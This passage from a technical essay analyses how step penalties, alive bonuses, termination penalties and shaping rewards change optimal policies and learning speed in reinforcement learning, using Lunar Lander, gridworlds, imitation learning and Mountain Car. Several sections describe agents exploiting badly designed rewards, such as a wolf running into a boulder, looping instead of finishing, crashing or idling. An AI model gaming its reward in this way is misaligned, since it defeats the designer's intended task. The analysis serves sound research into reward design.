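*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews several attempts to extend the theorem. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change over time. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any added reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time, which would have covered action costs. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the best policy. They proposed fading out the added reward during training, so that the agent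 finishes training on the original task.

Modern training software complicates the theory further, for example by rescaling rewards and reusing old experience. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews when the guarantees still hold under these practices. How quickly a shaping reward can change without destabilising the learner is still an open question.

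### Testing the lander

The lander's reward departs from the theorem's conditions in three ways. First, the engine penalties depend on the action taken, so they can change the best policy, as they should if fuel matters. The other two are in how the environment handles Φ.

**The missing γ.** The code in *lunar_lander.py* adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, without the discount factor. If the agent discounts, this is the same as potential-based shaping plus a hidden term:

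Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

When the craft hovers upright at a distance of 0.5 from the pad, in the scaled units of the observations, its potential is −50. At γ = 0.99, the hidden term is therefore −0.5 points a frame, compared with a penalty of 0.3 for firing the main engine. At the starting height, the hidden term is −1.41, nearly five times the main engine's penalty.

This term never appears as a separate number in the reward. A hovering craft receives a shaping reward of 0 per frame, whereas potential-based shaping would give it +0.5 to compensate for the delay in its later gains. Without that compensation, the agent has a reason to hurry. The craft can still earn 50 points by closing the distance, and delaying this by a second reduces the present value of those points by about 20. The fuel penalty for that second of hovering, discounted the same way, is only about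 7 points.

Leaving out γ therefore favours getting close, slow and upright early. It also makes a temporary lean lose points under discounting. With γ included, the shaping would not penalise the lean.

The hidden term depends on the discount factor γ used in training as well as on the environment. For the same hovering craft, it shrinks to −0.05 per frame at γ = 0.999, much smaller than the engine's penalty, and disappears at γ = 1. Two people training agents on the same lander can therefore in effect give them different penalties for delay by using different values of γ.

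To satisfy the terminal condition, the last step would have to subtract the potential the craft had just before it. The lander's code instead replaces the last reward with +100 or −100, so it never subtracts that potential. The table shows the effect on the three undiscounted episodes from the previous section.

| | Soft landing | Hard crash | Free fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return if the last step took the potential back | 211 | 11 | 41 |
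| Potential left at the end | +20 | −47 | −183 |
| Actual return | 231 | −36 | −142 |

If the potential were returned, the scores of the three episodes would differ only because of outcome and fuel. The free fall would score 30 points more than the hard crash, because both destroy the craft but the free fall uses no fuel. Not returning the potential reverses this order, which rewards gentler crashes.

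It also gives the agent its reason to land on the pad, since the +100 for landing is the same everywhere. If the last step subtracted the remaining potential, an undiscounted agent would do best to land wherever it used the least fuel.

With both the missing γ and the unreturned potential, the discounted sum of the lander's shaping rewards at γ = 0.99 equals a weighted average of Φ over the episode, minus the starting Φ. Each frame before termination has 0.99 times the weight of the frame before it. The last potential takes all the remaining weight, as though the lander stayed in its final state forever.

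A plain time penalty gives an agent a reason to end the episode by any means, because the penalties then stop. The lander's hidden term doesn't, because if the craft crashes with a potential of −183, that −183 applies to all the remaining weight. But early frames count most. At the start of a six-second flight of 300 frames, the final potential has only about 5% of the weight, so the agent has little reason to prefer the pad to the ground beside it. That weight grows as the craft descends, and the preference is close to full strength on the final approach.

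A designer could make the lander's shaping satisfy the theorem by multiplying Φ(s′) by γ and subtracting the old potential on the last step. The agent would then need a separate terminal reward for landing between the flags.

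## Theory: how the size of a step penalty changes the best behaviour

A step penalty that isn't potential-based shaping can change the best policy. For a penalty on elapsed time, this depends first on whether the agent can influence when the episode ends.

### Fixed and variable episode lengths

If every episode lasts exactly T steps, a time cost of c per step lowers every return by the same amount. Without discounting, that amount is cT. With discounting, it is

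S = c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)·c

Multiplying S by γ moves every term one place along, so S − γS = c − γ^T·c. Dividing by 1 − γ gives

S = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

This formula does not depend on what the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a contest that always lasts ninety seconds, a designer can set any step penalty without changing the best way to play.

Once the agent can influence T, the step penalty starts to matter, but discounting limits how much. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the total penalty is 1.85 points after fifty steps and 1.99 after a hundred, and it never exceeds 2. Without discounting, the total after a hundred steps is 10. A discounting agent therefore loses little more from a very long delay than from a moderate one.

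An agent that ends an episode receives no further rewards, which is equivalent to receiving zero on every later step. Negative step rewards therefore make ending the episode more attractive, and positive ones make it less attractive.

### When giving up pays

Suppose an agent can end the episode at once with a penalty of P. Alternatively, it can work for T steps at a cost of c each and collect a reward of G on the next step. Giving up returns −P, so it is the better choice when

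γ^T·G − c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) < −P

Without discounting, this reduces to T > (G + P)/c. Only the gap between the good ending and the bad one matters, divided by the cost of a step. With discounting, write C for c/(1 − γ), the cost of working forever. The condition becomes

γ^T < (C − P)/(C + G)

The table uses c = 0.1, G = 10 and P = 1, which resemble the values in a game where a simulated wolf, meant to catch sheep, learned to run into a boulder.

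| γ | Cost of working forever (C) | Giving up is better from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | unlimited | 111 steps |
| 0.99 | 10 | 80 steps |
| 0.95 | 2 | 49 steps |
| 0.9 | 1 | never |

At γ = 0.95, the reward for reaching a goal 49 steps away has a discounted value of only 0.81 points, while the discounted step penalties along the way add up to 1.84. The total of −1.03 is slightly worse than the penalty for giving up.

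Lowering γ makes the agent give up sooner at first, because the distant goal is discounted more heavily than the nearer step penalties. But it also limits the total penalty for continuing. At γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty for working forever is only 1 point, the same as for giving up, so even a very distant goal makes working the better choice. In general, the agent never gains by giving up if P is at least c/(1 − γ). Without discounting, no fixed P is large enough for every task length.

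If an agent is penalised for acting but not for idling, like the corridor robot, the same inequality applies with P = 0. With the other values unchanged, idling is better than going to a goal more than 100 steps away without discounting, or at least 35 steps away at γ = 0.95.

In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), a policy chooses at each step whether to call a simulator, and each call has a penalty of 1. With this penalty alone, a policy that never calls the simulator gets the highest possible return, 0, without reaching the target. The paper therefore adds a penalty for any episode that ends without success. With a budget of L calls, the worst successful episode returns −L, so the added penalty is set to make every failed episode return −L − 1. If the budget is 50 and an episode times out after 20 calls, the added penalty is 31 and the total return is −51.

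Standing still can be the best behaviour even when it is penalised at every step. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated pedestrians use energy both when walking and when standing. Walking at the most efficient speed uses energy twice as fast as standing still. Standing until the time limit therefore uses less energy than walking to the goal if the limit is less than twice the walking time. Longer episodes would slow down training, so the paper instead penalises a pedestrian that hasn't arrived by the energy it would need to cover the remaining distance.

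### Russell and Norvig's grid

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* contains a small example in which the best policy changes several times as the step penalty grows. A robot moves around a grid with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | | | | exit, +1 |
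| Middle | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| Bottom | start | | | corner |

Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A robot that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Future rewards are not discounted.

Gao's lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021) give the best policy for different ranges of the step reward. Solving the equations for the grid confirms two of the thresholds between ranges, 0.0221 and 0.0850, but gives 0.4526 instead of Gao's 0.4278 and 1.650 instead of 1.6284. The table uses the recalculated values.

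| Time cost per step | Best behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0 (a reward for each step) | Stay in the grid forever and avoid both exits |
| 0 to 0.0221 | Take no risk of entering the −1 exit, however long this takes |
| 0.0221 to 0.0850 | Accept some risk near the −1 exit, but mostly go the long way round |
| 0.0850 to 0.4526 | Take the short route past the −1 exit from columns 2 and 3 of the bottom row |
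| 0.4526 to 1.650 | Step into the −1 exit from the corner below it |
| Above 1.650 | Also step into the −1 exit from the cell to its left |

Two of these thresholds come from the corner cell. A robot there can leave safely by pushing against the bottom wall until it slips left, which takes ten steps on average. Walking left takes only 1.1 steps on average, but has a 1 in 9 chance of ending in the −1 exit. At a penalty of 0.0221 per step, the cell to the left is worth about 0.77, so slipping into the exit instead loses 1.77 points. Walking left therefore loses about 0.197 points from the risk and 0.025 from the step penalty, a total of 0.22. Pushing against the wall also loses 0.22, all of it from the step penalty. At higher penalties, walking left is better.

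At higher step penalties, the robot in the corner has to choose between going left and going up into the −1 exit. Going left reaches the neighbouring cell with probability 0.8 and the exit with probability 0.1, and going up swaps these probabilities. The robot should therefore aim for whichever has the higher value. The neighbouring cell's value falls to −1 at a penalty of 0.4526 per step, and above that penalty the robot does best to leave by the −1 exit.

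For a robot at the start, the best route changes only at a larger step penalty. The robot is five moves from the +1 exit and four from the −1 exit. Once the penalty reaches about 1.56 per step, its best route is along the bottom row to the −1 exit.

The best policy can stay the same across a wide range of step penalties and then change abruptly. As long as each step has some penalty, the thresholds where it changes depend only on the 2-point gap between the exit rewards, because adding the same amount to both rewards changes the return of every finished episode equally. The three thresholds, 0.0221, 0.4526 and 1.650, are about 1%, 23% and 82% of that gap.

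### Traps that discounting hides

In the grid, a bad ending stops the penalties, but a robot that falls down a staircase and gets stuck may keep incurring them. Sven Koenig and Yaxin Liu studied such traps in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2000) and extended the work in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2002). They compared two common ways to reward an agent for reaching a goal, which *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) also describes. The "goal-reward" form gives +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The "action-penalty" form penalises every step until the agent reaches the goal, so despite its name it is a time penalty.

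Koenig and Liu proved that, without discounting, the best plan under a per-step penalty is certain to reach the goal if any plan is certain to reach it. With discounting, neither a per-step penalty nor a reward for reaching the goal guarantees this.

Without discounting, a robot in a trap loses c at every step forever, so a plan with any chance of ending in a trap has an expected return of minus infinity, while a plan that is sure to reach the goal has a finite expected return. With discounting, the total penalty for being stuck forever is only c/(1 − γ), so a shortcut that risks a trap can have a higher expected return than a safe route.

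Suppose a ramp leads safely to the goal in 30 steps, while a staircase takes 5 steps but traps the robot with probability q. The time cost of an episode that takes T steps is c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), so the best plan has the highest average γ^T. A trapped robot never arrives, so its γ^T is 0. The staircase is therefore better when (1 − q)·γ⁵ > γ³⁰, which is equivalent to q < 1 − γ²⁵.

| γ | Highest risk of a trap at which the staircase is still better |
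| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 22% |
| 0.999 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0% |

The size of the step penalty doesn't appear in this condition, so with discounting, raising the penalty can't make the robot more careful about the stairs. A discounted goal reward also ranks the plans by average γ^T, so it has the same problem.

Koenig and Liu explain this by showing that discounting makes an agent behave as though it were optimistic about uncertain outcomes. At γ = 0.9, for example, an equal chance of arriving in 5 steps or 45 is worth as much as arriving in about 11 steps for certain, even though the average is 25 steps. They also propose a "selective state-deletion" method, which works with standard planners and eliminates the problem.

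The undiscounted guarantee fails if every plan has some chance of a trap, because every plan then has an expected return of minus infinity and a small risk scores the same as a large one. It also fails if the simulation terminates when the robot falls, because the step penalties then stop, and falling after 5 steps scores better than arriving after 30. In that case, a designer would need to add a large enough penalty for falling or reward for arriving.

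### Positive rewards that make agents stall

Positive step rewards cause the opposite error, in which the agent avoids finishing. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this error in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert's demonstrations, and the agent is rewarded for steps that resemble the expert's.

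Two common formulas turn D into a reward. The first, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it acts as an alive bonus. The second, log D, is never positive, so it acts as a step penalty. Standard implementations give 0 after termination with either formula, so the choice of formula affects whether the agent benefits from ending the episode, whatever the expert did.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states, 1, 2 and a goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, because it makes up half of both the expert's steps and the agent's. The move to the goal gets D = 2/3, because it makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's. The move from 2 back to 1 gets D = 0, because the expert never makes it.

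Under the always-positive formula, with natural logarithms, these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0 points. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44, so the agent gets more reward for going in a circle than for copying the expert exactly.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an agent that never finishes. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. The agent copies the expert until the last step, then alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one. It gives up the reward of R for finishing but later collects R on every second step. With a discount factor of γ, this is at least as good as finishing when γ/(1 − γ²) is at least 1, which means γ is at least about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the endless loop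 is worth nearly 50 times the reward for the last step.

The same bias can make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every step, so the agent received a constant positive reward and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, an agent trained with the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

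Jena and colleagues found the reverse with always-negative rewards. In two grid tasks where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, agents learned to reach it even with an untrained discriminator. In tasks that could also end in other ways, such as by opening the wrong door or touching lava, these rewards led to poor policies.

*DERAIL* (2020) turns this into a test for learning algorithms. An agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one.

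To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator learn a reward for the state after termination instead of fixing it at 0. The agent then earns a reward for finishing if the expert finished. This worked on the robot arm, but Jena and colleagues argue that the method can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one if both lead to the same final state. In their experiments, which used three random seeds, the method also produced poor policies when a task had several endings.

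Their own remedy is the formula log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. With a perfect discriminator, neither looping nor stopping early beats copying the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that agents trained with this formula often learn to end the episode early, because early in training the discriminator easily recognises their clumsy steps and those steps get negative rewards. The argument based on a perfect discriminator doesn't cover this stage.

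### What alive bonuses and termination penalties correct

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) plots how costs and early termination interact in a simple balancing task. A controller with one adjustable number has to keep a pendulum upright, and each step has a cost for leaning and a cost for effort. The best setting balances the pendulum. Another setting, which is worse but still better than those around it, lets the pendulum hang down without effort. An optimiser that makes small improvements can get stuck there.

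Ending the episode when the pendulum leans too far removes this false solution but creates another. Because every step adds a penalty, some settings now score well by driving the pendulum over the limit as fast as possible. Hämäläinen and colleagues found that either a termination penalty or an alive bonus reduces the problem.

These two remedies are closely related. Suppose the agent receives an alive bonus of b on every step before the one that ends the episode, step T. The bonuses add up to

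b(1 − γ^(T−1))/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γ^(T−1)·b/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the same for every episode. The second is a penalty of b/(1 − γ), applied on the last step and discounted accordingly. An alive bonus therefore affects the ranking of policies exactly as a termination penalty of b/(1 − γ) does. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 100 for ending the episode.

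If an agent loses k points for each step it balances, balancing forever loses a discounted total of k/(1 − γ), while falling at once loses almost nothing. Balancing becomes the better choice if the agent also receives a bonus greater than k per step, or if falling carries a termination penalty greater than k/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the penalty for falling at the start of an N-step episode has to exceed roughly kN.

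An alive bonus acts as a penalty on every ending, including success, because the agent loses all future bonuses when the episode ends. This does no harm in balancing tasks, where every termination is a failure. In a task with a goal, however, a bonus of 1 per step at γ = 0.99 makes staying alive forever worth 100 points, so the agent does better by avoiding a goal worth 50. A designer can prevent this by replacing the bonus with a termination penalty that applies only to failures.

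In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that some finite failure penalty makes every optimal policy safe if the system has states from which it can avoid failure forever, and fails within a bounded time once it has left them. The optimal policies are then also the best among all safe ones, and any larger penalty has the same effect. For a constant time cost, their formula reduces to the c/(1 − γ) above if we count the last step's time cost as part of the penalty.

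The required penalty can be much larger when the agent gains something on the way to failure, because discounting shrinks the later penalty relative to the earlier gain. Suppose an action earns 1 point now and makes a failure inevitable 100 steps later, while the rewards are otherwise equal. To deter this action, the penalty must exceed 1/γ¹⁰⁰, which is about 2.7 at γ = 0.99 but 169 at γ = 0.95.

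A very large penalty is harmless in theory but can hinder learning. Massiani and colleagues warn that it may cause poor exploration or make the problem hard to solve numerically, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

A penalty also can't reliably hold an agent to a chosen level of risk above zero. In one example, an agent can take a rewarding action that leads to failure, and the designer wants it to do so a tenth of the time. If the penalty is below 10, the best policy always takes the action, and if it is above 10, the best policy never does. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the action is equally good, so nothing makes the agent settle on a tenth.

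### Why a lander might hover

A lander that can't land reliably may do better by hovering. With the constants in *lunar_lander.py*, hovering through a full 1,000-frame episode incurs about 172 points of fuel penalties without discounting. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total is only about 17 points, because most of the penalties lie far in the future.

Suppose a landing attempt takes 50 frames and ends in a crash with probability q. A landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, so the attempt has an expected value of γ⁵⁰ × 100 × (1 − 2q), ignoring the shaping rewards and the fuel for the approach. At γ = 0.99, this is 60.5 × (1 − 2q), which falls below −17.2 when q exceeds 0.64.

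| γ | Present cost of hovering for 1,000 frames | Hovering is better if the chance of a crash exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 17 | 0.64 |
| 0.995 | 34 | 0.72 |
| 0.999 | 109 | never |
| 1 | 172 | never |

Without discounting, even a certain crash is better than hovering until the time limit, because a crash loses 100 points and hovering loses more. At γ = 0.99, an agent that crashes two times in three does better by hovering. An agent that lands reliably has no reason to hover at any of these discount factors.

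Including the approach fuel lowers the threshold. A craft that starts and ends its descent at rest burns about as much fuel per frame as a hovering one, so the two options cost the same until touchdown. From then on, the choice is between the landing gamble and further hovering. If hovering has a present cost of H, a landing earns G and a crash loses P, hovering is better when

q > (G + H)/(G + P)

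With the lander's values at γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.59, and it hardly depends on how far away the touchdown is. Some shaping rewards raise the threshold and others lower it. A rough estimate that includes them still gives about 0.6 for a craft that is about 2 units above the pad and crashes at 5 units per second.

Doubling the crash penalty to 200 lowers the threshold from 0.59 to 0.39, so an agent that is still learning has more reason to hover. Halving the penalty to 50 raises the threshold to 0.78. A skilled agent would land in either case, but a penalty can discourage a learner from practising the landing even when it doesn't change the best policy.

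Raising the engine penalty makes hovering less attractive but doesn't make landing easier. At about six times the current penalty, hovering for 1,000 frames incurs a discounted penalty of 100 points at γ = 0.99, the same as crashing immediately. Above that level, an agent that can't yet land gets a higher discounted return by crashing immediately than by hovering.

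## Experiments on how step penalties affect learning

The best policy under a reward function depends only on the task, but whether an agent finds it also depends on how the agent learns. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, the researchers generated about 10 million random reward functions for Russell and Norvig's grid and kept the 5,000 that made one chosen policy the best. They trained an agent on each for 10,000 steps and counted the steps on which its top-ranked action matched that policy. The counts varied considerably across the 5,000 reward functions.

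A step penalty can speed up learning by pushing an agent to try new actions, but it can also stop the agent from finding the reward that would have made those actions worthwhile.

### Why tried actions become unattractive

After each step, Q-learning updates the Q-value of the action the agent has just taken:

new Q = old Q + α·[reward + γ·(best Q in the next state) − old Q]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards its new target. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes takes a random one.

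Suppose a robot starts in the first of three cells, with a dock just beyond the third. It can drive left or right, and driving left in the first cell bumps it against a wall. Every step has a reward of −1, docking adds no further reward, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all Q-values start at 0. The table shows the first episode if the robot takes no random actions and goes left whenever the two actions have equal Q-values.

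| Step | Cell | Action | Target | Old Q | New Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | left (wall) | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | right | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | left | −1.45 | 0 | −0.725 |
| 4 | 1 | left (wall) | −1.45 | −0.5 | −0.975 |
| 5 | 1 | right | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 2 | right | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | left | −1.45 | 0 | −0.725 |
| 8 | 2 | right | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 9 | 3 | right (dock) | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

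Each action the robot tries loses value, so it switches to actions it has tried less. It reaches the dock in nine steps, even though it picks a wrong action whenever actions are tied in value.

If the robot instead earns +1 for docking and 0 on every other step, each update before the first docking replaces 0 with 0, so the robot learns nothing from its failures and wanders at random. In this short corridor, wandering to the dock takes only 12 steps on average. But in a corridor 20 moves long, where one of the two actions in each cell sends the robot back to the start, reaching the dock at random is like tossing 20 heads in a row. That takes about 2.1 million tosses on average, and each extra cell roughly doubles the number.

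Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the difference holds generally for tasks where an agent must reach a goal and actions have predictable results. With Q-values starting at zero and a reward only at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty of 1 per action, it grows at most in proportion to |A||S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For the 20-move corridor, this bound is on the order of 800 steps.

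Earlier work had concluded that a learner with no prior knowledge needed exponential time in such tasks unless the algorithm was improved. Koenig and Simmons showed that changing either the reward or the initial Q-values was enough to avoid this. Their longer paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), also shows that an agent needs even fewer steps if it learns a model of its actions or knows the layout of the state space in advance.

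### The role of the initial values

The penalty encourages exploration only because the initial Q-values are too optimistic. *Reward function and initial values*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, gives the threshold above which they are too optimistic. This threshold is r/(1 − γ), the discounted total for an agent that receives the same reward r at every step and never reaches the goal. Before the goal's reward has affected any Q-values, the first update of an action moves its Q-value from the initial value towards this threshold.

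| Initial Q-value | After the first update | Early behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above r/(1 − γ) | Tried actions look worse | Systematic exploration |
| Equal to r/(1 − γ) | No change | Random wandering |
| Below r/(1 − γ) | Tried actions look better | Going round in circles |

With r = −1 and γ = 0.9, the dividing line is −10, so an initial value of 0 leads to systematic exploration. With a reward only at the goal, the dividing line is 0, and the same initial value leads to random wandering. An alive bonus raises the line above 0, so an agent whose initial values are 0 tends to repeat whatever it did first.

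A designer can therefore get the same exploration without a penalty by adding a constant to every initial Q-value, which can replace a change in reward, as in potential-based shaping. At γ = 0.9, a Q-learner with a penalty of 1 per step and initial Q-values of 0 behaves exactly like one with initial Q-values of 10 that receives 9 points for docking and nothing on other steps.

Matignon and colleagues compared initial values in a maze of 20 by 20 cells, where a simulated mouse received a reward only at the cheese. Its moves went in the intended direction with a probability of 0.6. Compared with a mouse whose initial values were 0, a mouse with initial values above 0 found the cheese sooner in the first trials but took longer in later ones because it was still exploring. With initial values below 0, the mouse took so long to reach the cheese that the researchers didn't report the runs. A step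 penalty with initial values of 0 should also slow later trials, since it produces the same kind of optimism as initial values above 0.

### The action gap

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* tests a step penalty in a chain of 60 states. The agent starts at the left end, can move left or right, and has to reach the right end. The discount factor is 0.95. The researchers compared a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of 1 per step, and both together. The agents with a step penalty learned faster than the agent with only the goal reward, and adding the goal reward to the penalty made little difference.

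The researchers relate learning speed partly to the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. If the gap is small, a small error in the value estimates can make the wrong action look better.

| Reward scheme | Action gap |
| --- | --- |
| +1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| Both | 0.0509 |

These figures match the gap at the left end of the chain, 59 moves from the goal. A reward of 1 at that distance has a discounted value of 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. Wasting one step reduces it to 0.0461, a gap of 0.0024. Under the step penalty, wasting one step adds a sixtieth penalty at the end of the trip. That penalty also has a discounted value of 0.0485, so the gap is 20 times larger. The combined scheme's gap is the sum of the other two.

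The action gap probably isn't the reason the penalty helped here, though. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 would make the gap as large as it is with the penalty. But with zero initial values, this would multiply every Q-value by 20 and leave their order unchanged, so an agent that chooses by that order would behave exactly as before. Koenig and Simmons' explanation, that the penalty directs exploration, doesn't have this problem. The gap matters more when a neural network estimates the values, because the network's errors can be larger than a small gap.

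The same paper uses linear programming, an optimisation method, to design rewards for Russell and Norvig's grid. The method searches for rewards that keep the action gap large and still favour the intended policy when the agent looks less far ahead.

| | Step | +1 exit | −1 exit | Correct actions in 100,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards | −0.04 | +1 | −1 | 83,666 |
| Designed rewards | −0.0223 | +0.6119 | −1 | 88,364 |

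The scores are averages over 100 runs. Both sets of rewards include a step penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether having one helps. The designed penalty is smaller, both in absolute terms and relative to the difference between the exits (1.4% instead of 2%), so a larger penalty can't explain the improvement.

Varying the penalty along the route can speed up or slow down learning. On the 60-state chain, the researchers reduced the penalty from 1 to 0.7 at every third state as a small reward for progress, and the agent learned more slowly than with a constant penalty and goal reward. It learned faster when the rewards at those states rose gradually towards the goal.

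### Learning with neural networks

Koenig and Simmons' bound is of little practical use for a task like Lunar Lander. Dividing each of the lander's six continuous observations into ten intervals, and including the two leg contacts, gives 4 million states. With four actions, the bound of |A||S|² is about 64 trillion steps, or about 40,000 years of simulated flight. Agents learn such tasks much faster because a neural network generalises from the states it has visited to similar ones. But generalising can weaken the exploration effect, because a penalty for a tried action may lower the network's estimates for actions the agent has never tried.

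In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) provide indirect evidence that a step penalty can still help exploration. They used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed. They extended the valley on the left to make the goal harder to find, and trained agents with DQN, which estimates Q-values with a neural network. During training, they reset the car to its starting point at random moments.

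With a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a moderate rate of resets helped the agents reach the goal more often and learn faster. With a penalty of 1 per step, resets made little difference, and the highest rates were slightly harmful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that exploration was no longer the main obstacle, because the agent could now learn from every step.

Each condition had 2,048 training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. But the researchers tuned the algorithm separately for each reward, and the learning rate used with the step penalty was 40 times higher. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the change was due to the penalty. In the ordinary valley, agents found the goal reliably with either reward, and resets didn't help.

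A step penalty was less effective on a real machine. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained a cart on a rail to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it there. They compared two cost functions. The unshaped one assigned a cost of 0.01 to each step until the pole was nearly upright and the cart was near the centre of the track. The shaped one reduced the cost gradually as the pole rose, if the cart was near the centre. Both assigned higher costs near the ends of the track and a cost of 1 for hitting an end stop, which ended the episode.

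| | Shaped | Unshaped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful runs | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average episode of the best policy | 93 | 162 |
| Standard deviation, in episodes | 16 | 71 |

The averages for the unshaped runs exclude the one run that failed. In the four successful runs, the agent first found the target position after about 45, 70, 145 and 210 episodes, then improved quickly. In the fifth, it didn't find the position in 300 episodes. In both runs where a single recorded success was added to the training data, the agent learned as fast as in the shaped version. The difficulty was therefore in finding the target, and a flat penalty of 0.01 per step didn't reliably solve it.

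The initial values may explain why. The network's output layer limits its estimates to between 0 and 1, and before training they are around 0.5. At the γ of 0.98 that Lange and colleagues used, the discounted total of a 0.01 penalty per step, continued forever, is also 0.5. By Matignon and colleagues' rule, an agent with these initial values explores more or less at random.

Lange and colleagues set the end-stop penalty above this sum of 0.5, so that an agent would never do better by crashing on purpose. At γ = 0.999, which they used later in training, the sum would be 10, and a crash penalty of 1 would no longer deter an agent that couldn't balance the pole.

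### Learning to do nothing

An action cost can discourage exploration because it penalises trying things but not idling. In the original four-cell corridor, driving has a penalty of 1, waiting has none and docking earns 10. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and zero initial values, the robot soon docks in its first episode because driving and waiting have equal Q-values in each new cell. During that episode, the Q-value for driving falls to −0.5 in the first three cells and rises to 4.5 in the last.

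In the second episode, driving from the first cell has a Q-value of −0.5 and waiting has a Q-value of 0, so the robot waits. The Q-value of waiting never falls, however often the robot waits. If one action in ten is random, the robot needs 20 steps on average to leave each of the first three cells. Driving straight to the dock is still the best policy, but the value of reaching the dock spreads back only one cell at a time, and only when the robot happens to drive.

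The continuous version of Mountain Car is harder because an untrained agent may never reach the goal by accident. At each step, the agent chooses a force between −1 and 1 and loses 0.1 times the square of that force in points. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and the episode ends after 999 steps if the car hasn't arrived. An agent that chooses forces at random loses about 33 points over a full episode, while one that applies no force loses none.

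Until the agent first reaches the flag, its experience therefore favours smaller forces. Smaller forces also make the car less likely to build up enough speed to reach the flag, so the agent may settle on doing nothing.

The penalty is small enough that, without discounting, any successful episode scores higher than idling. Using full force on all 999 steps would subtract only 99.9 points. In the standard version of Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 point per step whatever it does, so idling doesn't avoid the penalty.

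Hämäläinen and colleagues plotted this kind of trap in the pendulum task described earlier. A weight w sets how heavily effort is penalised, and the controller's torque is the pendulum's lean multiplied by one adjustable number, θ. The best θ is about −0.1, and the false solution of letting the pendulum hang lies near 0.

Raising w makes most other settings worse and reduces the relative difference between the costs of these two, so even an optimiser that samples widely is more likely to converge on doing nothing. Longer episodes also made the false solutions more pronounced.

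Ending the episode when the pendulum leans 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, created the other false solution described earlier. That solution is at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over the limit.

Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, converting each penalty into a reward between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the lean or torque grows. An agent that ends an episode early then loses rewards instead of avoiding penalties. However, the conversion slowed the optimiser in their pendulum tests without early termination.

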